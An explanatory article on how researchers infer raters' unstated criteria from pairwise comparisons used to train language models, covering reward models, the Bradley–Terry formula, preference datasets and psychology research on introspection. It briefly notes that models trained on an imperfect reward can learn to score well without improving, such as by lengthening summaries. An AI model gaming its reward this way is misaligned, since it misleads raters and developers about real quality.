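# Inferring unstated evaluation criteria from pairwise comparisons

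## Pairwise comparisons in AI training

A pairwise comparison is a judgement that one of two options is better, given without a reason. Psychologists have long used such judgements to measure things that have no natural unit, such as the strength of an attitude. AI companies now collect them in large numbers to train language models (the programs behind chatbots) to give responses people like. The people who make the judgements, called raters, include paid annotators and ordinary users.

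A criterion is a consideration that makes a rater judge one option better than another. Raters can apply a criterion well without ever putting it into words, and a comparison does not require them to state it. Inferring unstated criteria means working backwards from a set of choices to the considerations that produced them.

For example, an AI system might write two summaries of each article for a daily news digest, and an editor picks one to publish. For a report on a council meeting, summary A reads, "The council approved the tram line, 7 to 2. Work starts in May." Summary B reads, "The council appears to have approved a new tram line for the city, and construction could possibly begin as early as May, although details may still change." She picks A within seconds, and she would pick it again next week. When a colleague asks why, she can say little more than that it reads better. She favours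 brevity and dislikes hedging (softening a claim with words such as "appears" and "possibly"), but she has never named either criterion, even to herself.

Real people have done the invented editor's job. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) hired raters to read Reddit posts and pick the better of two summaries. They published 64,832 of these comparisons and used them to train a model that wrote better summaries.

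### From a choice to a trained system

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with a language model that has already learned to predict text from a very large body of writing. Developers usually first have the model imitate good responses that people wrote, then use pairwise comparisons to train it further (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

Suppose the developers want better summaries and the editor is one of their raters. The prompt is the council report with an instruction to summarise it. The model generates summaries A and B, and she picks A. The resulting dataset record contains the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives as the usual form.

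Developers then use many thousands of such records to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single score. Training adjusts the reward model until preferred responses mostly score higher than rejected ones. After that, the developers no longer need a rater for every response. The language model writes new summaries, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring summaries become more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because the reward model is imperfect and, without a constraint like this, training can produce text that scores well without being any better.

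Training on comparisons worked in the Reddit experiment. Raters preferred the summaries of a fairly small model trained this way to the summaries written by the posts' own authors 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries. But the models trained on comparisons had also learned to write longer summaries, and when Stiennon and colleagues corrected for length, the raters' preference for them fell by about 5 percentage points. The raters had probably been rewarding length to some extent, which the editor dislikes. The stored choices didn't show that length was a criterion, and the researchers found it because they suspected it and tested for it.

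Not every developer trains a separate reward model. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) notes that pairs can also be used more directly to fine-tune the language model. Both methods require someone to choose between the items in each pair, and people still do some of this work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, dated June 30, lists "preference selection" among the tasks of the workers it engages through outside platforms.

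### Why developers collect pairs, and what the pairs leave out

AI developers use pairwise comparisons mainly because it is easier for people to choose the better of two responses than to write an ideal response or a rule that separates good responses from bad ones. Both of those writing tasks are hard, and for some subjects nobody can do either.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, worked on tasks of that sort, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip. It is unclear how to write a formula that rewards a backflip, and a person would struggle to demonstrate one by steering the robot's joints, but almost anyone can recognise one. The researchers showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which was better. In the experiments with hired contractors, each answer took three to five seconds on average. About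 an hour of such feedback was enough to train the backflip. The researchers also found that, in some domains, people could compare two clips more easily than they could score one numerically.

The argument is much the same for text. *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) calls choosing between two outputs "far less demanding" than producing an ideal one. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert makes the point with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different chatbot. A reader can say which poem is better even though there is no correct poem about a goldfish.

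Pairwise comparisons are convenient, but they don't record the reason for the choice. In the robot experiments, people could mark one clip as better, call the two equally good, or say that they could not compare them. The database stored the two clips and the verdict, but not the pairs that people had found incomparable. Lambert shows collection screens with finer scales, including one with eight steps from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but notes that almost everyone reduces the answers to chosen and rejected before training. Padmakumar and colleagues observe that each pair usually gets one such verdict from one person.

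Liu and colleagues reproduce a real comparison in which someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", who had left office years earlier. The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change and that it is always good to check the latest sources. The rater preferred the second answer, probably because it was accurate. But it was also longer, more polite and more hedged, and the record would look the same if one of those qualities had decided the choice. The editor might well have picked it too, despite the hedge.

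### The Bradley–Terry model

To train a reward model, developers need a rule that connects scores to choices. A rule under which the higher score always wins would be too strict, because people disagree even about tasks they have defined themselves. The researchers in the summary experiment, who had set the standard for a good summary, agreed with one another on only 73% of the pairs they checked. The usual rule therefore gives a probability:

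P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses, and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed in 1952. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone had published a closely related model in 1927.

If the two scores are equal, the gap is 0 and the probability is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. If A scores one point higher, the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−1)), which is about 1/1.37, or 73%. If A scores two points higher, e^(−2) is about 0.14 and the probability rises to about 88%. The second point adds less than the first, and no gap is large enough to bring the probability to 100%. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, using the difference between two players' ratings to estimate how likely one is to beat the other.

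Training uses the formula to work backwards from known choices to unknown scores. The reward model starts with more or less arbitrary scores and improves them pair by pair. Suppose it scores summary B, which the editor rejected, one point higher than A. The formula then gives her actual choice a probability of only 27%. The training procedure computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of that probability, which here is 1.31. If A had been one point ahead, the penalty would have been 0.31. The procedure adjusts the reward model to reduce the average penalty over all the pairs, which in this case means raising A's score relative to B's. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) identifies this method as logistic regression, the standard way of predicting yes-or-no outcomes, applied to differences between scores.

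Researchers sometimes adjust the formula to allow for rater error. The unadjusted formula predicts that a rater will almost never pick an option that scores far below the other, but people sometimes misread things or press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability of picking the higher-scoring option never exceeds 95%, however wide the gap. Because the formula uses only the gap between scores, a score of 4 has no meaning apart from the scores of other responses.

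To score a text, a network first converts it into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Liu and colleagues give the length of this list as 768 numbers for the small version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and 12,288 for its successor, GPT-3. The simplest kind of reward model computes the score as a weighted sum, multiplying each number by a fixed factor and adding the results. Training on comparisons sets the factors. The embedding of summary A surely holds some information about its length and its lack of hedging, but no entry in the list is labeled "brevity". A reward model could therefore predict the editor's choices very well without helping her understand how she makes them.

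### Two datasets: PRISM and Community Alignment

Most companies keep their comparison data private, so outside researchers rely on a few public collections. Two of these are especially useful for studying criteria because they record which choices came from the same person.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records conversations that 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, had with 21 language models between 22 November and 22 December 2023. Participants first completed a survey about how much they cared about qualities such as factual accuracy, creativity and good writing, and described in their own words how an AI system should behave. Each participant then opened a conversation on a subject of their choice, and up to four models replied. Participants rated every reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers stored as a number from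 1 to 100 without showing it to them. These ratings are not strictly pairwise comparisons, but they convert easily into pairs (a reply rated 80 beats one rated 55), whereas the ratings cannot be recovered from the pairs. After each conversation, participants also rated how much various qualities had mattered to their choice. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations, with both the participants' stated priorities and their actual judgements.

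Kirk and colleagues used embeddings to see what people had talked about. They turned each opening prompt into 768 numbers and had a program group prompts with similar numbers. This produced 22 topics, and 30% of the prompts fit none of them.

PRISM's models date from 2023, all its participants spoke English, and its sample leans towards white, Western and educated people. *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces a rival dataset, also criticizes the Western tilt. For someone like the editor, a less obvious but more important weakness is that the researchers told the models to keep replies to 50 words or fewer, so that length would not sway the ratings. This was sensible for their purposes, but it gave participants who strongly prefer brevity few chances to show it.

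*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced Community Alignment, a newer and larger dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Raters chose the best of four responses, so each choice yields three pairs, with the chosen response preferred to each of the others. The researchers had a model write most of the opening candidates as a set and told it to make them differ, because responses generated separately tended to express similar values. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 shared prompts, so researchers can see where raters disagree about identical text.

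The median rater made 67 comparisons, against 19 in PRISM according to the same paper, which makes it easier to work out one person's criteria. Raters also explained 44% of the comparisons in writing. One, for example, praised a response for "its measured advice". These notes partly supply the reasons that ordinary records leave out, but they contain only what the rater could put into words, and the editor would presumably write "reads better". The paper also reports on about 15,000 other people in the same five countries, but they took a separate survey with ready-made responses to 60 everyday prompts, and their answers are not part of the 233,319 comparisons.

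### Language models as judges

Human raters are slow and cost money; the Community Alignment raters earned between $28 and $90 an hour. Researchers therefore often use a language model as a judge. They give it a prompt, two responses and an instruction such as "say which response is more concise", and treat its answer like a rater's choice. Unlike the editor's criterion, the judge's is stated before it makes any choice. If somebody proposes "brevity" to explain the editor's choices, a judge can apply that criterion to thousands of pairs, and the researcher can count how often its choices match hers.

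The results of this method are only as reliable as the judge. Zhang and colleagues used a judge built on OpenAI's GPT-4o to decide which of two responses leaned further towards a given set of values, such as traditional rather than secular ones. On model-generated responses that the researchers had selected by hand and labelled for the test, it was right 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the language and the values. On 120 pairs from PRISM, which nobody had designed to be easy to tell apart, it was right 86% of the time for traditional against secular values and 78% for self-expression against economic or physical security. An error on roughly one pair in five is tolerable for spotting a broad trend, but much more worrying for inferring what one person wants from only 67 choices.

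Researchers commonly test a judge by counting how often it picks the same winner as a person. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) tests both judges and reward models this way, using pairs of AI-generated hypotheses that scientists had rated and leaving out pairs they had scored equally. Leaving out ties makes the test cleaner, but it hides one way judges and people can differ. In a small blind comparison of a model before and after training, *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports that the majority verdict of four language-model judges favoured the trained version on 63% of pairs and the original on 13%, with 23% tied. Non-expert human raters favoured the trained version on 51% and the original on 9%, leaving about 40% of pairs without a winner. Both groups thought the training had helped, but the people were much more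 likely to say it had made no difference.

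## Why people cannot always state their criteria

An editor of a news digest prefers summary A to summary B but can only tell her colleague that it reads better. There are at least four possible explanations. She may be applying a criterion she has no words for. If her colleague presses her, she may give a reason, such as accuracy, that had no effect on her choice. She may name a broad quality like "clarity" when she is responding to sentence length. Or she may have had no opinion about hedging until she saw it in summary B.

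These cases look alike to the colleague and to anyone who reads the stored record, but they need different tests and differ in how much anyone can learn from her choices.

### Criteria that people apply but cannot describe

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses without being able to put it into words. As the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966, "we can know more than we can tell". His example was that most people can pick an acquaintance out of a crowd but cannot explain how. He also noted that police had begun giving witnesses a large collection of pictures of noses, mouths and other features, so that a witness who could not describe a face could put it together by choosing among them. Similarly, pairwise comparisons let the editor show that she dislikes hedging by rejecting hedged summaries, even though she could not write a rule against it.

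Experts often cannot state their criteria, and their advice can suffer for it. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) found that novice maths tutors wrote better replies to pupils' mistakes when they used advice a language model had extracted from expert tutors' replies than when they used advice experts had put into words themselves.

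A researcher could test whether the editor has a tacit criterion by giving her pairs of summaries that are identical except that one of them hedges. If she prefers the plain version nearly every time, she is applying a criterion against hedging, whether or not she can state it. The researcher could then ask her to write instructions for a few people to choose on her behalf, and count how often their choices match hers on new pairs. If a statistical model fitted to her past choices matches her clearly more often than they do, her instructions left out something that influenced those choices.

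People who cannot state their criteria may be able to learn to. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* considers whether people miss some of their own mental processes because they are not attending to them. It suggests training people to attend inwardly while they choose, for example between cars that differ in price, looks and horsepower, and then checking whether the importance they say they gave each feature comes closer to what their choices imply. If the training worked, some criteria that seem tacit would be ones people had not noticed they were using.

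### Reasons that had no part in the choice

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little direct access to the causes of their own judgements. They thought people usually explain a choice by applying a general theory about why people choose things, so the explanation is correct only when the theory happens to be correct.

Nisbett and Wilson's best-known evidence came from a study presented as a consumer survey. They showed 52 passers-by four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which pair was of the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, possibly because they looked from left to right and put off deciding. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

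In another experiment, the researchers looked for the opposite mistake, where people cite an influence that had no detectable effect. They had 152 students read an episode from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how strongly the episode affected them (the averages differed by less than 0.1 on a seven-point scale), but 86% of those who had read the description said it had added to the impact. Students who saw the description only after reading the episode predicted much the same effect. The researchers therefore learned nothing from the readers' reports that an outsider could not have guessed.

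AI raters could easily make the same mistake. People expect raters to care about accuracy, so a rater may write "it was more accurate" even when accuracy didn't decide the choice. A researcher can check the explanation by varying the quality the rater cited and holding everything else constant. If the editor is right that she chose A for its accuracy, she should also prefer the more accurate of two summaries that are equally brief and blunt.

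Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion attracted critics at once, and some of its weaknesses can be seen in their own results. In one study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent, where the expected answer was "Tide". Across eight questions of this kind, memorising the related words doubled the share of students who gave the expected answer, from 10% to 20%. Students explained their answers by saying, for instance, that their mothers used Tide. But about half of those who gave the expected answers would presumably have given them anyway, so their explanations may have been correct.

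In 1978, Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly could not report. They also reanalysed one of the related experiments and found evidence that its participants had some access to their reasons. They thought it was more useful to ask when people have such access than whether they have it.

In a 2014 review of research on unconscious influences, Ben Newell and David Shanks argued that many tests of awareness were too weak to support the conclusions drawn from them. In a fair test, people are asked promptly about what actually drove their decision. The stocking experiment arguably fails this standard. A shopper who examines the pairs one at a time, and switches whenever the next pair seems at least as good as the best so far, will often finish on the last pair. If she says she chose it for its quality, she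 is describing her decision correctly, and position mattered only because it set the order in which she looked. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly argues that critics of introspection have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself, and that only the process is a proper object of introspection.

This seems right about the stockings, but it explains less about the Updike readers, who named an influence that had no measurable effect. Some of them, though, may have said yes only because that seemed to be the expected answer. Wilson himself accepted in *Strangers to Ourselves* (2002) that the 1977 claims had gone too far.

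A later experiment avoids some of these difficulties by asking people to explain choices they had not made. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

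Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 switches, or 13%, when they happened. Counting people who said afterwards that they had noticed something raised the figure to no more than 26%. Making the two faces less alike did not make participants notice more often. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a switch found them just as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations for ordinary choices. Some participants cited a feature that only the face they had rejected had. A few cited a feature of the face they had originally chosen, such as a smile when the picture in their hand showed a solemn woman, so they still remembered part of their original reason. The same research group later repeated the experiment with the tastes and smells of consumer goods, and participants noticed no more than a third of the switches overall.

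Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness. If someone handed the editor summary B and falsely told her she had picked it, she might well praise its careful tone. The researchers mentioned the radical possibility that people also make up their explanations for ordinary choices, but the experiment can't establish that. People may invent reasons when a trick leaves them with nothing true to report and still give accurate ones otherwise. Anyone collecting reasons from raters can more safely conclude that fluency and confidence are no evidence that an explanation is correct.

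### When giving reasons changes the judgement

Asking people for a reason can also change the preference it is supposed to explain. In Wilson and Schooler's *Thinking too much* (1991), 49 students rated brands of strawberry jam. Those who first analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with experts' ratings than those who simply rated the jams. In a second study, 243 students considered which college courses to take. Some analysed their reasons, and others rated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than the choices of students who did neither.

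The researchers proposed that analysing reasons can draw people's attention to poor criteria, which they then use to choose. They suggested that rating many attributes can push overall judgements towards the middle, making the options seem more alike. The editor's colleague could unintentionally have the first effect on her. If "it covers more detail" is the only reason she can put into words, she may start choosing the more detailed summaries.

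Expert opinion is a questionable standard for anyone's taste in jam, and a student who moves away from the experts has not necessarily made a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accepted that a changed attitude is not in itself worse, and might even be called better informed, but argued that the change can have bad consequences. Who was right about the jam hardly matters for inferring criteria. Requiring raters to justify each choice before making the next may change what they choose.

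### Stated weights and fitted weights

The experiments so far mostly test whether one particular factor influenced a judgement. Other researchers try to measure all the influences. They give a person many cases that vary in known ways, such as patients with different symptoms, and record the person's judgement of each. They then use regression to find the weights that best reproduce the judgements, a method known as policy capturing. They also ask the person how much each factor mattered, for example by having them divide 100 points among the factors, and compare the two sets of weights.

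Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed the early studies in 1971 and found that the weights people said they used only partly matched the weights fitted to their judgements. Judges tended to overstate the importance of minor factors and understate how heavily they relied on a few major ones. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) draws a similar conclusion from the literature since then. People have some insight into their own judgements, but how much they appear to have depends on how researchers measure it.

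One reason is that stating a weight is harder than recognising one. In 1992 Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty reported that people could often pick out the weights fitted to their own judgments from a set that included other people's, which suggests they had some self-knowledge. The editor might recognise "dislikes hedging, likes brevity" as a description of herself even though she could not have written it herself.

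People can also have trouble recognising their own criteria. In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, 32 British family doctors tried to identify their own prescribing policies among those of their colleagues. They were no better at recognising the policies they had stated than the ones researchers had derived from their decisions. A doctor's failure to recognise the weights fitted to their decisions therefore does not show that the weights are wrong, since the doctor might not recognise their own stated policy either.

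*Self-insight research as (double) model recovery* (Rakow, 2014) describes such research as comparing two attempts to recover a person's policy, one from their choices and one from their words. If the results differ, the person may lack insight, but the statistical model may also be wrong or the questions may have been poor.

The best recent evidence suggests that the statistical models were often wrong. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues had participants make 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films. A table described each option by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic for the homes. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute.

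Earlier researchers usually assumed that people weigh all the attributes and add up the results. Some people take shortcuts, such as always choosing the larger home, and a model that leaves out those shortcuts can make those people look less self-aware than they are. Morris and colleagues therefore fitted several models to each person and found that only 40% of participants had weighed and added up all the attributes.

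With this correction, people knew their own weights rather well. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, the average correlation between a person's stated and fitted weights was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another and 0.57 for films. Some participants had an easy task because they had used only one attribute and just had to name it. Excluding these participants, the averages were 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. The researchers also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes, and their average guess was 0.44.

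Morris and colleagues tested whether people could have done this well simply by remembering their choices and working out what explained them. They showed each participant's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accuracy. The observers did reasonably well, but the participants did better, with average correlations higher by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. The participants probably had some direct awareness of how they had decided, unless they were relying on other private knowledge, such as memories of earlier choices.

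This is strong evidence against the idea that people are generally blind to their criteria, but weaker evidence about raters of AI text. The participants saw every attribute named in a table, had to wait seven seconds before each choice, and knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they were choosing. The editor has no table with a row for hedging, so she would have to notice and name that attribute before she could report a weight for it. Even with the table, accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the measured traits, including how insightful people believed themselves to be, reliably predicted who would do well.

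### Broad qualities and concrete cues

If the editor did state her criterion, she would probably say something like "clarity" or "gets to the point". She could be telling the truth even though a researcher who has measured sentence length, word count and hedging might find that none of them matches what she said.

The psychologist Kenneth Hammond's 1955 lens model, which drew on earlier work by Egon Brunswik, offers one way to think about such cases. In the model, a person cannot observe a quality such as informativeness directly and has to infer it from cues. A reader might take length, specific numbers and a confident tone as signs that a text is informative. The name comes from the usual diagram, which places the cues between the quality and the judgement, like a lens.

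Later researchers turned the picture into an equation. Leaving out a term for whatever the cues do not capture, it is:

r = G × R_e × R_s

Here r is the correlation between a person's judgements and the true quality. R_e is how well the cues predict the quality, R_s is how well they predict the person's judgements, and G is how closely the person's use of the cues matches the best use of them. Suppose the cues predict informativeness well but imperfectly (R_e = 0.8), and a rater uses them in nearly the right proportions (G = 0.9) but not very consistently (R_s = 0.7). Then r is about 0.50. If the rater applied the same weights with perfect consistency, r would rise to 0.72. In a 2008 meta-analysis, Natalia Karelaia and Robin Hogarth combined decades of studies that used this framework.

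The model separates the quality a rater wanted from the text features that influenced the rater's choice, which people easily confuse. The quality is something the rater perceived, while the features are cues the rater may never have thought about. A rater who answers "the informative one" may be right about the quality without knowing that length made the text seem informative. In the PRISM data, Chen and colleagues found that people who said a quality mattered to them favoured models that other participants perceived as strong on it, but did not favour replies that scored higher on a text measure designed to capture it.

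When people say they chose a summary because it was more informative, a researcher could test whether length influenced them by padding a summary with words that add no information. One group would choose between the padded and original versions, and another would rate how informative each one is. If padding raises both the choice rate and the ratings, people are probably choosing the summary that seems more informative, as they say, and using length to judge that. If padding raises only the choice rate, length affects their choices directly, and "informative" was the wrong explanation.

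The ratings need careful interpretation, because overall liking can affect how people rate particular qualities. Nisbett and Wilson showed students an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him behave warmly and half saw him behave coldly. His appearance, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both versions, but most students who saw the warm one found them attractive, while most of the others found them irritating. The students denied that liking or disliking him had affected these ratings. Those who saw the cold version said the opposite, that his accent and mannerisms had made them dislike him. A reader who enjoys a padded summary might call it informative for a similar reason, so it would help to also check how many facts readers can recall.

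### Criteria that form during the judging

All the explanations so far apply only if the editor had a criterion when she chose, and she may not have had one. Someone who has never read a machine-written summary has had little reason to form a view on how much hedging it should contain. Psychologists call a preference "constructed" when a person forms it while answering.

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira et al., 2024) introduced the term "criteria drift" for changes of this kind in people who evaluate AI output. In the study, nine professionals who use language models at work checked how well a model had identified the entities, such as companies and people, mentioned in a set of tweets. They marked outputs as good or bad and listed criteria for a good output, and a tool called EvalGen turned those criteria into automatic checks.

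Participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they worked out what their criteria were by grading. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one said. They added criteria when they met a kind of bad output that they had not foreseen, and they reinterpreted the criteria they already had. Two participants began with the rule that every extracted entity must be a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to relax the rule so that only most entities had to be proper nouns. Several participants realised that they needed to change earlier grades, and one twice marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with grades already given.

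The proper-noun example also suggests that participants may have been overfitting, adjusting their standards to the particular outputs in front of them, rather than discovering what they wanted. Requiring every entity to be a proper noun is reasonable, but a rater could give up on that rule after seeing a model break it repeatedly. The same people might have kept the strict rule if they had started with a better model.

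Shankar and colleagues considered whether the criteria might have settled if participants had graded for another hour or two. They thought this unlikely, because the criteria were adapting to the outputs and new outputs would keep arriving. They compared this to courts, where new cases keep testing what a standard means, and to teachers who revise a marking scheme as they discover which mistakes their students make. But a study of nine people doing one task can't show how long criteria keep changing. Participants also graded outputs one at a time, so criteria may change differently in pairwise comparisons.

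Later work confirms the drift but doesn't settle the objection. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) asked experts and lay users in nutrition and mathematics teaching to write criteria twice, first after reading only the prompt and again after seeing the model's answers. They had five language models do the same. Criteria changed between the two steps, and after seeing the answers, all three groups wrote criteria about features the answers happened to contain. Only the experts and lay users also responded to errors and gaps in the answers. Szymanski and colleagues warned that criteria written by language models alone could overfit to flawed answers, but the experts and lay users had also shifted their criteria towards the answers they saw.

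Neither study distinguishes a criterion that forms during judging from a tacit one that the judge later puts into words. Either way, the editor starts with nothing to say about hedging and ends with a firm rule against it. A researcher could tell the two apart by looking at her earlier choices. If she was already rejecting hedged summaries on the first morning, she had the criterion before she could state it. If only her later choices show this pattern, the criterion probably formed during judging. The researcher should also have her judge some of the early pairs again, and compare her with people who judged the same pairs twice without writing any criteria, because everyone changes some answers by chance. To check for overfitting, the researcher could have two groups start on outputs from different models and see whether they arrive at the same rules.

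### What choices can reveal in each case

Inference from choices is most useful for tacit criteria. The editor's record of accepted and rejected summaries contains the pattern that she cannot describe. An analyst can look for this pattern if some pairs differ in hedging but not in length. The analyst can then show her the result to see whether she recognises it.

Choices also help when a rater gives the wrong reason, because the analyst can ignore the reason and fit a model to the choices. But the model may capture a pattern that the rater would not accept as a reason. A model fitted to the stocking survey would predict that shoppers choose the pair on the right, which doesn't help anyone make better stockings. Similarly, if the editor learned that she tends to pick whichever summary she reads last, she would want the training to correct for this tendency, not copy it.

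A rater may say they want a broad quality, such as information, but choose by a concrete cue, such as length. The analyst needs to know both. From the choices alone, the analyst might conclude that the rater wants longer answers. A system trained to write longer answers could then add words without adding information, and disappoint a rater who had truthfully said they wanted information.

When criteria form during judging, there may be nothing fixed to infer. Suppose the editor didn't mind hedging on Monday but couldn't stand it by Friday. A single weight fitted to the whole week's choices would show a mild dislike, which matches her view on neither day. Fitting only her later choices would describe her better, but those standards grew out of reading one model's summaries, and a model with different faults might have left her with different ones.

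## How choices can reveal hidden dimensions

A statistical model fitted to the editor's choices can estimate how much weight she gives to criteria she has never named. An analyst who suspects that brevity and hedging matter can measure both in every summary, and then only has to estimate their weights. Without such a guess, the analyst also has to identify the relevant properties, which is harder and leaves more room for mistakes.

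### What a latent dimension is

A latent dimension is a property that differs between responses and that an analyst infers from choices without the rater naming it. More precisely, it is a rule that gives each response a number, where the difference between two responses' numbers helps predict which one a rater will choose. The rater's weight measures how strongly that difference affects the choice, and in which direction. The dimension is latent, or hidden, because the stored record contains neither the numbers nor a name for them.

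A feature of the text, such as word count, can be computed without knowing what raters thought. Chen and colleagues computed twelve such features of the PRISM replies and kept them separate from the qualities participants perceived and the reasons they gave. A latent dimension may match a single feature, a blend of many, or nothing that anyone has thought of measuring.

A dimension is a way in which responses vary, such as how much they hedge, and a criterion is a rater's view of which end of that dimension is better. The editor marks summaries down for hedging, while a colleague who checks the digest for legal risk might want more of it. Their choices depend on the same dimension, but with weights of opposite sign.

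A dimension can also predict choices without causing them. If the plainer summaries that the editor prefers happen to contain more semicolons, a dimension based on semicolon count will predict her choices even if she never notices them.

### When the analyst knows what to measure

In the 1970s, market researchers took on the easier version of the problem, in which the features are already known. Conjoint analysis shows people products described by their attributes, such as flats with different rents, sizes and distances from work, and infers how much each attribute is worth to them. Paul Green and Vithala Rao brought the method into marketing, according to the history in *Your Reviews Replicate You* (2026), and Green and V. Srinivasan later standardised it. Early studies asked people to rate whole products, which soon became tiring because five attributes with three levels each make 243 possible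 products. Jordan Louviere later replaced the ratings with choices, which are closer to what shoppers do.

The usual model gives each option a score by adding up its features, each multiplied by a weight:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

Here f₁ is the amount of the first feature and w₁ is the person's weight on it. Putting this score into the Bradley–Terry formula gives:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(w₁[f₁(A) − f₁(B)] + w₂[f₂(A) − f₂(B)] + …)

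Only the differences between the two options matter. If two summaries hedge equally, the analyst can't learn from the editor's choice between them how much she minds hedging.

Suppose that her weight is +1 for brevity and −2 for hedging, where a unit of brevity is ten fewer words and a unit of hedging is one more hedged claim. The formula then predicts how often she will pick a summary that differs from its rival in these ways:

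| How the summary differs from its rival | Difference in score | How often she picks it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten words shorter | +1 | 73% |
| One more hedged claim | −2 | 12% |
| Ten words shorter, with one more hedged claim | +1 − 2 = −1 | 27% |

In the original pair about the tram line, summary A is 14 words shorter than B and has three fewer hedged claims. This gives A a lead of 1.4 + 6 = 7.4 points, so she should pick it more than 99.9% of the time. That fits with her choosing within seconds and being ready to make the same choice next week. But the pair is almost useless to the analyst, because she would still pick A about 98% of the time if both her weights were half as large.

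The analyst can recover the weights by reversing the calculation. The sigmoid function turns a difference in score into a probability p, and the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), turn p back into a difference in score. If the editor picks the shorter summary 73% of the time, her weight on brevity is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. If she picks the more hedged one 12% of the time, her weight on hedging is ln(0.12/0.88), or about −2. The analyst can check these weights against the remaining rate. She picks summaries that are both shorter and more hedged 27% of the time, which gives log-odds of ln(0.27/0.73), or about −1, the sum of the two weights. If she had picked them half the time, the log-odds would have been 0, which would have contradicted the assumption that her criteria simply add.

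The analyst has to estimate these rates from a limited number of choices. With 100 choices between summaries that differ by ten words, chance could easily put the estimated weight on brevity anywhere from about 0.6 to 1.4. With 20 choices the range is roughly 0 to 2, so the analyst could barely tell whether the person choosing cares about brevity at all. Real pairs also differ in several features at once and by uneven amounts, so analysts use logistic regression to find the weights that make the observed choices most probable.

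Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, fitted a more elaborate model of this kind to 115,396 votes from Arena, a website where people type a prompt, see replies from two unnamed language models and vote. They described each reply by thirteen features, including length, tables, emoji, links and tentative hedging, and had a language model score its accuracy. They let the weights vary by prompt and by user. Accuracy mattered most overall, but users differed widely in how much they valued it.

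They then used the fitted model to simulate a program that picks the best of ten models' replies. With only the prompt as input, the program's pick beat the best single model's reply 54% of the time. With the user's weights as well, it did so 65% of the time. Both figures are the fitted model's predictions, not votes by real people, so they are only as accurate as its estimates of people's tastes. If those estimates are roughly right, a single set of average weights describes many users badly.

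*MedArena* (2026), which collects clinicians' preferences between models, uses nearly the same equation for the opposite purpose. It includes weights for length, headers, lists and bold text to separate the effects of style from the quality of the content. An analyst looking for unstated criteria would instead treat those weights as findings. The equation can't show whether a weight on length is a bias or a criterion, since a clinician with a patient waiting might have good reason to want a short answer.

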